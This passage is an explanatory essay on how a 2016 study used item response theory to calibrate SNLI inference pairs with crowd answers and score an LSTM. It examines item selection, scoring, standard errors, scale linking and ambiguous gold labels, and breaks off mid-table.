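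In 5GS, agreement did drop, from a kappa of 1 for the original votes, which were unanimous by construction, to 0.60 for the crowd's. Part of the drop is due to the loose filter, which let in some pairs that were unanimous by luck. Still, the crowd agreed less on SNLI's cleanest pairs than the original annotators had on all the pairs together, including the disputed ones. The trusted workers had probably come to apply the labels in the same way, which people doing the task once had no chance to do.

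Contradiction lost the most. Lalor and colleagues suggest that workers made different assumptions about whether the two sentences described the same thing, and that some hypotheses written to contradict a caption could be true in another context. In a follow-up on how difficulty affects neural networks, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, describe the same kappas as moderate agreement and interpret the disagreement as a sign that the pairs vary in difficulty. (Some of the pairs may simply be ambiguous, which is a different matter.)

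### Counting the abilities

Before fitting any model, Lalor and colleagues read the 180 pairs and removed six with faulty grammar or meaning, including the one about soccer players and football players. They then had to find out whether the remaining 174 measured one ability or several.

If two items depend on the same ability, people who get one right tend to get the other right too, so correlations between items are evidence of a shared ability. Ordinary correlations work badly for answers scored 0 or 1. If 95% of people get one item right and 50% get another right, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who solved the harder item also solved the easier one. Easy items would then seem to depend on the same ability just because they are easy.

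The tetrachoric correlation avoids this by assuming that each answer depends on a hidden, normally distributed quantity and is right when that quantity passes a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities for two items. For example, if half of the crowd gets each item right and a third of the crowd gets both right, the ordinary correlation is 0.33 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.50.

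For 90 items, these correlations form a 90 × 90 table with ones on its diagonal. The table's eigenvalues always add up to 90, and they show how much of the variation a few underlying dimensions could account for. If all the items measured one ability and every correlation were 0.2, one eigenvalue would be 18.8 and the other 89 would each be 0.8. If the items instead formed three groups of 30, with correlations of 0.4 within a group and 0.1 between groups, the eigenvalues would be 18.6, 9.6, 9.6 and 87 of 0.6. Three stand out, so an analyst would conclude that the items measure three abilities. Real correlations are less tidy, so researchers plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and look for the point where they level off.

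Lalor and colleagues found three abilities in each set, and confirmed the number by comparing models with different numbers of abilities. To work out which items belonged to which ability, they rotated the model's axes towards a meaningful pattern, which doesn't change how well the model fits. Each ability corresponded to one gold label. Recognizing contradictions was a different ability from recognizing neutral pairs, for example, and from then on they analysed the items for each label separately.

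The three scales may reflect workers' answering habits rather than three skills of understanding. A worker who answers "neutral" whenever in doubt will do well on neutral pairs and badly on the rest, and a more decisive worker will do the reverse. Such habits alone could make items with the same gold label correlate. They would also affect the scores, because all the items on a scale now have the same correct answer. A respondent who always chose "neutral" would get every item right on the neutral scale and every item wrong on the other two. A high score on one scale therefore means little unless the scores on the other two are at least reasonable.

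### Testing each item

Lalor and colleagues had six groups of up to 30 items, one for each label in each set. For each group, they compared a model with one ability to a model with two, to check that one was enough. They began with the three-parameter model and tested whether each item's guessing parameter differed significantly from zero. If it didn't, they used the two-parameter model for that item. Every item in the final scales had two parameters.

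This doesn't prove that nobody guessed. Estimating the guessing parameter requires enough test-takers of very low ability. In a crowd of 980 with normally distributed ability, only about 22 people are below −2. For an item of difficulty −2, one would have to estimate the parameter from the answers of those 22.

The researchers then removed items if their curves didn't match the answers, they depended on other items, or their discrimination was too low.

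The test they cite for the curve comes from Orlando and Thissen, who introduced it in *Likelihood-Based Item-Fit Indices for Dichotomous Item Response Theory Models* (2000). It sorts the workers by their total number of right answers on the scale. For each total k, it compares the share of workers who got the item right, O_k, with the share implied by the fitted model, E_k. With N_k workers at each total, the statistic is

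S-X² = Σ_k N_k (O_k − E_k)² / (E_k (1 − E_k))

Suppose 100 workers each answer 20 of 28 items correctly, and 58 of them get a certain item right where the model predicts 70. That total adds 100 × 0.12² / (0.70 × 0.30) = 6.9 to the sum. If the curve were correct, each total would add about 1 on average. A 28-item scale has 27 usable totals, since everybody with 0 or 28 has the same answer on every item. Subtracting 2 for the item's estimated parameters leaves 25 degrees of freedom, so the sum for a correct curve should exceed about 38 only 5% of the time. Older tests grouped people by ability estimated from the model being tested, whereas totals can be counted without it. Very low totals are rare, so analysts often merge neighbouring ones, and *S −X2 Item-Fit Index* (Kim and Lee, 2023) compares several ways to do it.

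The test for dependence between items is from Chen and Thissen (1997), in *Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory*. It takes two items and counts how many people got both right, only one right, or neither. An invented example with 1,000 people:

| | Both right | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the model | 700 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
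| Observed | 730 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each item has 820 right answers in both rows, so neither looks wrong on its own. But the answers to the two items agree more often than a shared ability would explain. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the number the model predicts and adding the results gives 900/700 + 900/120 + 900/120 + 900/60 = 31.3. Chen and Thissen found in simulations that, without dependence, this statistic nearly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With a value of 31.3, the two items clearly depend on each other.

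A shared premise is one possible cause of local dependence. *Detecting local item dependence* also describes chains, in which the answer to one item affects the answer to the next, and items that require the same mental process. In NLI, a worker might decide halfway through that two captions always describe the same photo, and answer all later contradiction pairs differently. The statistic doesn't distinguish these causes, and it is also affected when a group of items measures a second ability.

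Such dependence seems uncommon in some newer test sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a related measure, the correlation between the parts of two items' answers that ability does not explain. This correlation exceeded 0.20 for 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, and for 0.2% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even at 1%, a 30-item scale would have about four dependent item pairs out of 435.

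Finally, the researchers removed items whose curves were too flat to separate weak respondents from strong ones. They refitted the model to the remaining items and retested them, because the ability estimates depend on which items are in the scale. They stopped when no more items failed, after two to six rounds.

Repeated testing also removes some sound items. At the usual 5% level, about nine of 174 sound items would fail the curve test by chance in the first round alone, and about 22 of the 435 pairings of items in a group of 30 would appear dependent. Lalor and colleagues don't give the thresholds they used or the number of items each test removed, but other researchers can retrace the steps because Lalor has published the crowd's answers and the code for each scale in *Evaluation Scales with Item Response Theory*.

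### The items that remained

The final scales have 124 items, 76 from 5GS and 48 from 4GS. They include about 66% of the contradiction items from each set, or 20 out of 30. These figures imply that 5GS lost only 4 of its other 60 items, while 4GS lost 2 neutral items and all 30 of its entailment items. Those 30 entailment items are more than half of the 56 items lost in the whole study.

Lalor and colleagues built no scale for the 4GS entailment items because a model with one ability didn't fit them and a model with two didn't divide them in an interpretable way. They don't say what was special about these items, but two of their examples suggest an explanation. One has a man on stilts in a bright costume and the hypothesis that he is performing, which depends on what one assumes about people on stilts. The other has a couple standing back to back and the hypothesis that two people are facing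 away from each other, which requires picturing how the couple stand. If each item is doubtful for a different reason, the items may not measure a common ability.

Besides the snow and soccer pairs described earlier, the paper lists other examples of pairs that were kept or removed. The two difficulty values come from the 2017 follow-up.

| Premise | Set and gold label | Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
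| A toddler playing with a toy car next to a dog | 4GS, neutral | A toddler plays with toy cars while his dog sleeps | Kept |
| People were watching the tournament in the stadium | 4GS, contradiction | The people are sitting outside on the grass | Kept, difficulty 0.51 |
| Two girls on a bridge dancing with the city skyline in the background | 5GS, neutral | The girls are sisters | Kept, difficulty −1.92 |
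| A woman is kneeling on the ground taking a photograph | 5GS, entailment | A picture is being snapped | Kept |
| Two men and one woman are dressed in costume hats | 4GS, neutral | The people are swingers | Removed, no reason given |
| Man sweeping trash outside a large statue | 4GS, contradiction | A man is on vacation | Removed, no reason given |
| A couple is back to back in formal attire | 4GS, entailment | Two people are facing away from each other | Removed, curve almost flat |
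| A man on stilts in a purple, yellow and white costume | 4GS, entailment | A man is performing on stilts | Removed, curve doesn't rise throughout |
| Football players stand at the line of scrimmage | 5GS, neutral | The players are in uniform | Removed, no reason given |
| Man in uniform waiting on a wall | 5GS, entailment | Near a wall, a man in uniform is waiting | Removed, no reason given |

Some of the items removed without explanation seem to have gold labels that a careful reader would reject. Football players at the line of scrimmage almost always wear uniforms, for example, so a knowledgeable reader might well choose entailment over neutral. But Lalor and colleagues stress that they selected items by how well they fitted the model, not by whether the label was right. The pair with snow and rain, whose label is just as debatable, stayed in.

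The procedure can keep an item even when most people reject its gold label. Four of SNLI's five annotators called the stadium item a contradiction, but its difficulty is above 0, which in the two-parameter model with normally distributed ability means that fewer than half of the new crowd agreed. Lalor and colleagues remark in the 2017 follow-up that some stadiums have lawn seating. The item stayed because the workers who did choose contradiction also tended to choose it on the other contradiction items. Another example in the follow-up pairs a sentence about nine men singing in tuxedos with one about nine women singing in dresses. Its difficulty is 0.08, so an average worker had slightly less than an even chance of calling it a contradiction. Both sentences can be true unless they describe the same scene, so the contradiction scale may partly measure how readily people assume that they do.

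The five scales have these ranges of difficulty and discrimination:

| Scale | Difficulty b, lowest to highest | Discrimination a, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5GS contradiction | −2.77 to 0.70 | 0.85 to 2.73 |
| 5GS entailment | −3.25 to −1.90 | 0.78 to 2.61 |
| 5GS neutral | −2.08 to −0.56 | 1.27 to 3.60 |
| 4GS contradiction | −1.83 to 1.28 | 0.89 to 2.75 |
| 4GS neutral | −2.15 to 0.39 | 1.13 to 3.31 |

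Even with the flattest curves removed, the sharpest item in each scale has about three times the discrimination of the flattest remaining one. NLI items therefore differ in how well they separate weak from strong respondents, so two people with equal total scores can have different estimated abilities.

The hardest 4GS items are more difficult than the hardest 5GS items with the same label, as Lalor and colleagues had assumed. The comparison is only approximate, because they calibrated each set separately and put zero at the average ability of its own crowd. They recruited both crowds in the same way, so the averages are probably close.

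### What a scale of easy items can measure

Most of the difficulties are negative, so an average worker would get most of these items right more often than not. The entailment scale is the most extreme, since even its hardest item has a difficulty of −1.90, and only about 3% of a normally distributed crowd would be below that level. Its easiest item has a difficulty of −3.25, lower than the ability of practically everyone who took the test, so the estimate extrapolates from the upper part of the curve.

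By the item information formula, such a scale can't measure average and strong respondents precisely. If an item's difficulty is d units below a respondent's ability, its information is at most 0.44/d², whatever its discrimination. The hardest entailment item is 1.90 units below an average respondent's ability, so its limit is 0.44/1.90² = 0.12. Thirty items at this limit would have a total information of 3.7 and a standard error of 0.52. The actual scale has fewer and mostly easier items, so its standard error is larger. For a respondent one standard deviation above average, it is at least 0.80. The difference between an average worker and one at the 75th percentile is about 0.67, which is hardly more than the error.

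Lalor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difficulties are very low for a test of people, but consider the range appropriate for NLP systems. That made sense for systems whose ability might be well below the crowd's average. The contradiction scales are much more useful for a system above that average, since they include items with difficulties of 0.70 and 1.28.

### Whether to drop what doesn't fit

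Removing flat items loses almost no information. An item with a discrimination of 0.2 has an information of at most 0.01, so it would take a hundred of them to match the peak information of one item with a discrimination of 2. An item with the wrong curve is harmful because it distorts the ability estimates. For instance, if the best readers tend to reject the gold label, doing so lowers their estimated ability even though they read well.

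Followers of Rasch go further and argue that an item that doesn't fit the model doesn't belong in the test, because it isn't measuring the same thing as the others. Research in medicine gives this some practical support. *Rasch fit statistics and sample size considerations for polytomous data* cites research on two questionnaires that screen for anxiety and depression. With the misfitting questions removed, the questionnaires identified patients at least as well as before, judged against a psychiatric interview. But the article also notes that keeping such questions did little or no harm.

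Results from AI test sets support the practice more strongly, because items that fit badly there are often defective. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions and looked for those on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, according to a reference judgment made by language models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had human experts check the questions flagged by their statistics, including those with negative tetrachoric correlations. In the best case, 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid.

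Truong and colleagues, though, use the statistics only to decide which questions experts should review, and don't delete anything automatically. Stanford AIMS Lab justifies this caution by noting that an item that correlates poorly with the rest may have an error or may require a real skill that the others don't. The 2016 procedure can't distinguish between these cases. If 20 of 30 contradiction items depend on assuming a single scene and 10 depend on vocabulary, the larger group will dominate the ability estimate. The vocabulary items will then seem to have flat curves or fit badly, and the procedure will remove them over a few rounds. The final scale will fit well but cover less of what NLI researchers wanted to test.

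Test designers often keep badly fitting items for this reason. *Cross‐Cultural Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version*, a study of a questionnaire on how stroke patients manage daily activities, found that the questionnaire's reliability stayed the same or improved without the problematic items. The researchers still recommended keeping all of them in clinical use, because each covers something a patient needs to be able to do. Zhao and Hambleton (2017), in *Practical Consequences of Item Response Theory Model Misfit*, add that deleting items is likely to make scores less reliable and less valid. The 2016 sample was balanced by label but not by type of inference, such as everyday knowledge or word meaning, and the selection didn't account for type either. The most obvious gap is in entailment, which is missing every item on which an SNLI annotator had dissented.

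A good fit after so much selection is also weak evidence that the model is right. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that deleting enough items can almost always make data fit the Rasch model, even if the data are noise. The two-parameter model is more flexible, so the danger is at least as great. Lalor and colleagues selected the items and fitted the final model on the same answers. With nearly a thousand workers per set, they could have selected items using half the workers and checked the fit on the other half, which would have made items that passed by luck easier to spot.

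Zhao and Hambleton recommend judging misfit by its practical consequences. In their example, based on a statewide school exam, choosing a badly fitting model instead of a good one changed scores by up to two points and the pass or fail result for about 1,000 students (2%). The equivalent for NLI would be to score a range of systems on all 174 items and on the 124, and see whether their order changes. Lalor, Wu and Yu could not make this comparison in 2016 because they scored only one system.

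## Scoring a system on the calibrated items

Lalor and colleagues scored one system, a neural network that Bowman and colleagues had published with SNLI. It was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time. The LSTM labelled every item in a scale, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong against the gold label, as they had for the workers. They then estimated the LSTM's ability from its pattern of right and wrong answers. They kept the item parameters at their calibrated values, so the LSTM's answers did not affect any item's difficulty or discrimination, and its ability was expressed in standard deviations from the average worker.

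### From a response pattern to an ability

As in calibration, multiplying the chances of each right and wrong answer at a given ability θ gives the probability of the whole response pattern. This is the likelihood, L(θ), and the simplest estimate of ability is the θ that maximizes it. Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* works through an example with three items, whose discriminations are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 and whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. A person misses only the second item. The search starts from an arbitrary guess of θ = 1, where the curves predict a better result than the person achieved, and the sum of a(x − p) over the items is −0.403. Dividing this by the total information at that point, 0.520, gives a correction of −0.77, so the next guess is 0.23. Two more rounds bring the estimate to 0.32. Its standard error is 1.23, wider than the spread of the whole population, because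 three answers provide little information.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of θ when every answer is right, because raising θ always makes the pattern more probable. Briggs shows this in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* with 1,500 students who answered 31 items from a Colorado mathematics test. The two students who got everything right and the one who got everything wrong have no finite estimates. A good NLI system could easily have the same problem on a short scale of easy sentence pairs.

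Lalor and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate, which avoids the problem. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about θ before seeing any answers. Theirs was the standard normal distribution, so they treated the LSTM as if it were a random member of the crowd. (Whether a neural network belongs on a human scale at all is a separate question.) Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of θ after the answers:

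posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ) × exp(−θ²/2)

The peak of this curve is the posterior mode, and its average is the posterior mean. Either can serve as the score. Lalor and colleagues don't say which they chose, but they used the R package mirt, and according to R Documentation's *fscores {mirt}* its scoring function returns the mean unless the user asks for something else. The mode is easier to work out by hand. At the mode the slope of the log posterior is zero:

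Σ a_i(x_i − p_i(θ)) − θ = 0

The term −θ comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards the crowd's average. The prior also adds exactly 1 to the information, so the approximate standard error is

SE(θ) = 1 / √(1 + I₁(θ) + … + I_N(θ))

In Baker's example, adding the prior would move the estimate from 0.32 to 0.13 and cut the standard error from 1.23 to 0.77. The three answers supply 0.68 units of information and the prior supplies 1, so most of the apparent precision comes from the assumption that the respondent resembles the crowd.

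The prior's pull weakens as the number of items grows. In the Colorado data, the standard deviation is 1.16 for the maximum likelihood estimates (leaving out the infinite ones) and 0.92 for the posterior means, but the two correlate at 0.99. The prior reduces the spread of the scores but hardly changes their order. It can still matter on long tests. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) simulated tests of 12 to 1,200 items and found that the posterior mode and mean were always finite but approached their large-sample behaviour much more slowly than maximum likelihood did.

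Researchers still score language models in much the same way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, uses the 2PL model, a standard normal prior and the posterior mode.

### Why only a weighted sum of the answers matters

In the 2PL model the log odds of success on an item are a(θ − b), which allows a useful rearrangement of the log-likelihood. Each item contributes x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), which equals x log(p/(1 − p)) + log(1 − p), or x·a(θ − b) + log(1 − p). Adding up the items and including the prior gives

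log posterior = θ × Σ a_i x_i − Σ a_i b_i x_i + Σ log(1 − p_i(θ)) − θ²/2 + constant

The second term depends on the answers but not on θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The third and fourth terms depend on θ but not on the answers. The answers can therefore affect the estimate only through the first term, which contains

W = Σ a_i x_i

W is the sum of the discriminations of the items a system answered correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab also states that this weighted score plays the same role in the 2PL model as the number of correct answers does in the Rasch model. Two systems with the same W have identical posteriors, and so the same mode, mean and standard error. The mode is the θ at which Σ a_i p_i(θ) + θ = W, where Σ a_i p_i(θ) is the expected weighted sum.

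This example uses four invented sentence pairs. Two have high discrimination (a = 2.5) and two have low discrimination (a = 0.9). In each group, one pair is easier (b = −1.5) and the other is harder (b = −0.5). The percentile in the table is the share of a normal distribution that lies below θ.

| Pairs answered correctly | Accuracy | W | θ (posterior mode) | Standard error | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
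| All four | 100% | 6.8 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 71st |
| Both sharp pairs | 50% | 5.0 | −0.23 | 0.58 | 41st |
| One sharp and one flat pair | 50% | 3.4 | −0.72 | 0.53 | 24th |
| One sharp pair | 25% | 2.5 | −0.97 | 0.53 | 17th |
| Both flat pairs | 50% | 1.8 | −1.17 | 0.53 | 12th |
| None | 0% | 0 | −1.70 | 0.57 | 4th |

A system that gets only the sharp pairs right scores almost a standard deviation higher than one that gets only the flat pairs right, although both have an accuracy of 50%. Getting one sharp pair right even gives a higher score than getting two flat pairs right. Both effects appear in the 2016 study, where Lalor and colleagues plotted workers' estimated ability against their number of right answers on the 4GS contradiction scale. Workers with equal totals had different abilities, and some with higher totals had lower ones.

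With four items, though, the difference between the two systems at 50% is not very reliable. It is 0.94, with a standard error of √(0.58² + 0.53²) = 0.79. The prior has also narrowed the gap, which would be 1.30 under maximum likelihood, with the systems at −0.35 and −1.65. Using posterior means instead of modes would give −0.14 and −1.18, a shift of 0.09 for one system and 0.01 for the other.

Difficulty doesn't appear in W. A system that gets the easier sharp pair right and misses the harder one has the same score as a system that does the opposite. This seems unfair to the second system at first, since it solved the harder problem. But it also failed the easier one, and under the model these two surprises cancel out exactly. The ratio between the probabilities of the two patterns is

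[p₁(1 − p₂)] / [(1 − p₁)p₂] = exp(a(b₂ − b₁)) = exp(2.5 × 1) ≈ 12

The usual pattern is 12 times as likely as the reverse at every ability, so which of the two a system produces is no evidence of high or low ability. Difficulty still affects the score because it determines which θ corresponds to a given W. If all four pairs were harder, the same W would imply a higher ability.

Livingston warns that scoring by response pattern can go wrong when a test taker gets difficult items right and misses easy ones, since no level of ability makes such a pattern likely. If the pairs that are hard for an NLI system differ from those that are hard for people, its 2PL θ and standard error would still look ordinary.

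The 3PL model treats these cases differently because it allows for lucky guesses. The weight of a right answer changes from a to a × L/p, where L is the chance of working out the answer and p is the total chance of getting it right, including by guessing. The fraction L/p is the probability that a right answer wasn't a guess. If the guessing parameter is 1/3 and θ = −1, a right answer counts for 2.28 on the easier sharp pair but only 1.16 on the harder one. Missing the easy pair now lowers the estimate of θ more than missing the hard one, and because the weights depend on θ, no fixed weighted sum can replace the full pattern of answers. All the items on the 2016 scales had two parameters, so the simpler rule applies to the LSTM.

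### The LSTM's scores

Lalor and colleagues scored the LSTM separately on each of the five scales and reported its accuracy alongside:

| Scale | θ | Percentile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5GS entailment | −0.133 | 44.83 | 96.5% |
| 5GS contradiction | 1.539 | 93.82 | 87.9% |
| 5GS neutral | 0.423 | 66.28 | 88.0% |
| 4GS contradiction | 1.777 | 96.25 | 78.9% |
| 4GS neutral | 0.441 | 67.00 | 83.0% |

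The LSTM was most accurate on entailment, but it did slightly worse there than the average worker. It was much less accurate on contradiction, yet did better than more than 90% of workers. Lalor and colleagues conclude that high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean good performance by human standards. If accuracy is high and θ is close to 0, the test set was easy for both the system and people.

From 5GS to the harder 4GS, accuracy falls by 9 points on contradiction and 5 on neutral, while θ hardly changes on neutral and rises a little on contradiction. The researchers take this as a sign that θ measures a system consistently whether the test is easy or hard, whereas accuracy depends on how hard the items are.

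In theory, the estimate of θ should not depend on whether the items are easy or hard. Baker illustrates this with a person of average ability who takes ten items with an average difficulty of −2 and then ten with an average of +1. The two estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, if all the items measure the same trait and their parameters are on a common scale. The 2016 results are compatible with this principle but are weak evidence for it, partly because they come from a single system.

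### Two different sets of pairs

In each row of the table, θ comes from the 20 to 30 items that remained after selection, while accuracy comes from all the pairs that had been eligible for the sample, such as every pair that all five annotators had labelled as entailment. A fall in accuracy on these larger sets therefore doesn't show that accuracy also fell on the items used to estimate θ.

The LSTM's θ of 1.539 on the 5GS contradiction scale looks like the score of a system that got all, or nearly all, of the 20 items right. If the items all had a discrimination of 1.7 and their difficulties were evenly spaced over the published range, from −2.77 to 0.70, a perfect score would give a θ of about 1.5, one error 1.0, two errors 0.7 and three errors 0.5. With 87.9% of these items right, the LSTM would have made two or three errors and scored around the 70th percentile instead of the 94th.

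Luck could explain the difference, or the selection may have favoured pairs that suited the LSTM. The LSTM may also have seen some of the pairs in training, since about 37,000 of the nearly 57,000 pairs with five votes belong to SNLI's training portion, and Lalor and colleagues don't say whether they kept the sampled pairs out of its training data. Reporting the LSTM's accuracy on the scale items would have made the comparison with θ much easier to interpret.

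### Missing standard errors

Lalor and colleagues report θ to three decimals without standard errors. For the invented version of the 5GS contradiction scale, the standard error at the LSTM's level is about 0.6. A similar calculation for 4GS contradiction, with 20 items spread over that scale's range, gives about 0.5. The LSTM's two contradiction scores differ by 0.24, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.75. The two neutral scores differ by only 0.02, and the same approach gives a standard error of roughly 0.5 for that difference.

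The scores are therefore similar, but a true difference of one standard deviation could easily have gone undetected. The prior also makes agreement more likely because it pulls both estimates towards 0, most strongly where the items provide the least information about the respondent.

These standard errors also leave out the error in the item parameters. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) notes this as a limitation of the usual practice of calibrating first and scoring afterwards. With nearly a thousand workers per set, the error in the item parameters is probably small except for the easiest items.

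### The ceiling of an easy scale

The entailment result has the additional problem that the scale is so easy. Imagine 25 items that all have a = 1.7 and b = −2.5, which is close to the middle of the published ranges for 5GS entailment. Since the items are identical, only the number of errors matters:

| Errors | Accuracy | θ (posterior mode) | Standard error | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 63rd |
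| 1 | 96% | −0.45 | 0.57 | 33rd |
| 2 | 92% | −0.88 | 0.45 | 19th |
| 3 | 88% | −1.16 | 0.38 | 12th |

No system can score above the 63rd percentile on these 25 easy items. A perfect score only shows that the system isn't weak, so the prior largely determines the ability estimate, θ. Making the test longer helps very little. A perfect score on 100 such items would give a θ of only 0.72, at the 76th percentile.

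A single error lowers the score by 30 percentile points. If the item missed had a discrimination of 0.78, the lowest on the real scale, θ would be about −0.05. The LSTM's −0.133 falls between these two one-error results, so its place just below the average worker may well depend on one sentence pair. The standard error at that level is at least 0.44, by the limit on information worked out earlier for the real entailment scale. Two standard errors either side of −0.133 span the 16th to the 77th percentile.

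The percentiles Lalor and colleagues report match the area under a normal curve below θ, rounded to two decimals. They therefore describe where an ability of that size would fall among the crowd's true abilities, not how many workers the LSTM outscored. On the invented scale, about 60% of a normally distributed crowd would get all 25 items right and another 19% would make one error. A perfect system's place at the 63rd percentile doesn't show that it would outscore 40% of the crowd and tie with the other 60%. A system with one error would outscore only 21%.

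The scale is thus part of the reason that high accuracy can come with an average θ. Lalor and colleagues are right that 96.5% was ordinary by the crowd's standards. But on a scale like the invented one, an outstanding reader of entailment and a fairly good one would both answer every item correctly and receive the same score.

### Linking the two sets

Baker's condition of a common scale is also in doubt. Lalor and colleagues set zero at the average of a different crowd for each set, and the crowds had no items in common. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015) stress in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* that using the same convention twice doesn't produce the same scale. If the 4GS crowd were 0.3 standard deviations weaker than the 5GS crowd on contradictions, with the same spread, the LSTM's 1.777 would correspond to 1.48 on the 5GS scale.

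Converting one scale to another takes two constants, u for the unit and v for the zero point:

θ* = uθ + v, a* = a/u, b* = ub + v

The starred values are on the scale one wants to use. As in the IQ example, the chances of success stay the same. The difficulty lies in finding u and v, and the commonest solution is to give some of the same items to both groups. The mean/sigma method compares the difficulties of these shared items in the two calibrations:

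u = SD(b*) / SD(b), v = mean(b*) − u × mean(b)

Suppose both crowds had answered ten contradiction pairs in common, whose difficulties had a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the 4GS scale, but −0.6 and 0.8 on the 5GS scale. Then u = 0.8 and v = −0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.12. The LSTM's 4GS score of 1.777 would become 0.8 × 1.777 + 0.12 = 1.54, almost exactly its 5GS score. These means and standard deviations are invented, and other values could move the two scores further apart.

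Other methods, such as Haebara and Stocking-Lord, match the whole curves of the shared items instead of only their difficulties. Shared items can behave differently in the two groups, so analysts usually check them first. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits a provisional link, then drops the worst-fitting 10% of the shared items and refits the link, up to five times. It also gives more weight to items with more responses.

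Shared respondents work as well. In *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, the same people took both versions of an exam, and the constants were calculated from the means and standard deviations of their two sets of ability estimates. For the 2016 study, this would have meant asking some workers to label all 180 pairs, about an hour's work. Another option is to calibrate everything together. Chen and colleagues point out that this automatically puts all the parameters on one scale if people answer different subsets of the items that overlap enough.

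Without any overlap, the comparison depends on assuming that the two crowds were equally able. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, say that linking is unnecessary when this assumption holds, but add that it may not hold for real tests. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting*, a study that put ten medical questionnaires on one scale, says the assumption is usually appropriate only if people from one population receive the different items at random.

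The 2016 crowds may have come close to this, since Lalor and colleagues recruited both in the same way. If chance alone had decided who labelled which set, two crowds of about 980 would typically differ in average ability by only 0.05 standard deviations, much less than the LSTM's standard errors. But Lalor and colleagues don't describe assigning workers at random, and workers on crowdsourcing marketplaces choose their own tasks, so the crowds could differ for other reasons, such as the time of day when each task went online.

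The workers' existing answers allow a better test of whether θ depends on item difficulty. The 4GS contradiction items range in difficulty from −1.83 to 1.28 and already share a scale, so one could split them into an easier and a harder half and estimate the ability of each of the 976 workers separately from the two halves. If θ does not depend on item difficulty, the two estimates should differ by no more than their standard errors and shrinkage toward the prior can explain. The same split would work for any number of NLI systems.

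## Ambiguous sentence pairs and wrong gold labels

Every ability estimate so far depends on marking each answer right or wrong against the gold label, which makes sense only if each pair has one correct label. One of the 180 pairs in the 2016 study has the premise "Two dogs playing in snow", the hypothesis "A cat sleeps on floor" and the gold label contradiction. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019) ranked the pairs from easiest to hardest for people, and this one came 168th. Its words and grammar are simple, but it ranked as hard because many workers called it a contradiction and many others called it neutral.

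Both answers are reasonable. If the two sentences describe the same photo, the hypothesis is false, because the photo shows dogs playing outdoors and not a cat asleep on a floor. If they describe different scenes, the hypothesis could be true, since a cat can sleep on a floor while two dogs play in the snow somewhere else. SNLI's writers assumed a single photo, so the gold label is correct by the corpus's convention. But a worker who doesn't know the convention, or who reads the sentences strictly, can choose the other answer without having misunderstood them.

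IRT doesn't separate this kind of split from real difficulty. In the 1PL model, which Lalor and colleagues used for the ranking, an item's difficulty depends only on how many people gave the gold label. Suppose 40% of a crowd with normally distributed ability gives the dogs and cat pair its gold label, contradiction, while everyone else understands the pair but chooses neutral. Its difficulty is about 0.5, the same as for a pair with a tricky double negative that only 40% of the crowd can work out.

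The split also affects scores. A reader who made no mistakes but interpreted three pairs like this one strictly would drop from the 93rd percentile to the 69th on the invented 20-item contradiction scale used earlier to interpret the LSTM's result.

### Disagreement that persists

Such splits would matter less if they came from carelessness, since a large enough crowd would reveal the true label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether carelessness explains them, using 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They asked 50 people per pair to move a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

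"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" tested whether raters' disagreements were just noise, on the assumption that noise would scatter the ratings around a single value in one bell curve. For each pair, the study set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. A second curve that only reflected who happened to answer would make the predictions for the ten unseen ratings worse, but it rarely did. For 20% of the pairs, the second curve had a weight above 0.2. For most of the other pairs, the ratings clustered around one value.

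Raters split on one SNLI pair apparently because they disagreed about whether the two descriptions could refer to the same scenario, as with the dogs and the cat. They split on other pairs over the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

The best-known collection of such disagreements is ChaosNLI, from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs whose gold label had only three of the five original votes, the group that Lalor and colleagues had excluded in 2016. They also screened workers much more strictly. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs, and the team later blocked 14% for mistakes on pairs with a near-unanimous answer.

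The new majority differed from the gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These were the most disputed pairs, and those with differing labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The table has two pairs from SNLI, with shortened premises, and three from MultiNLI.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | 100 new votes |
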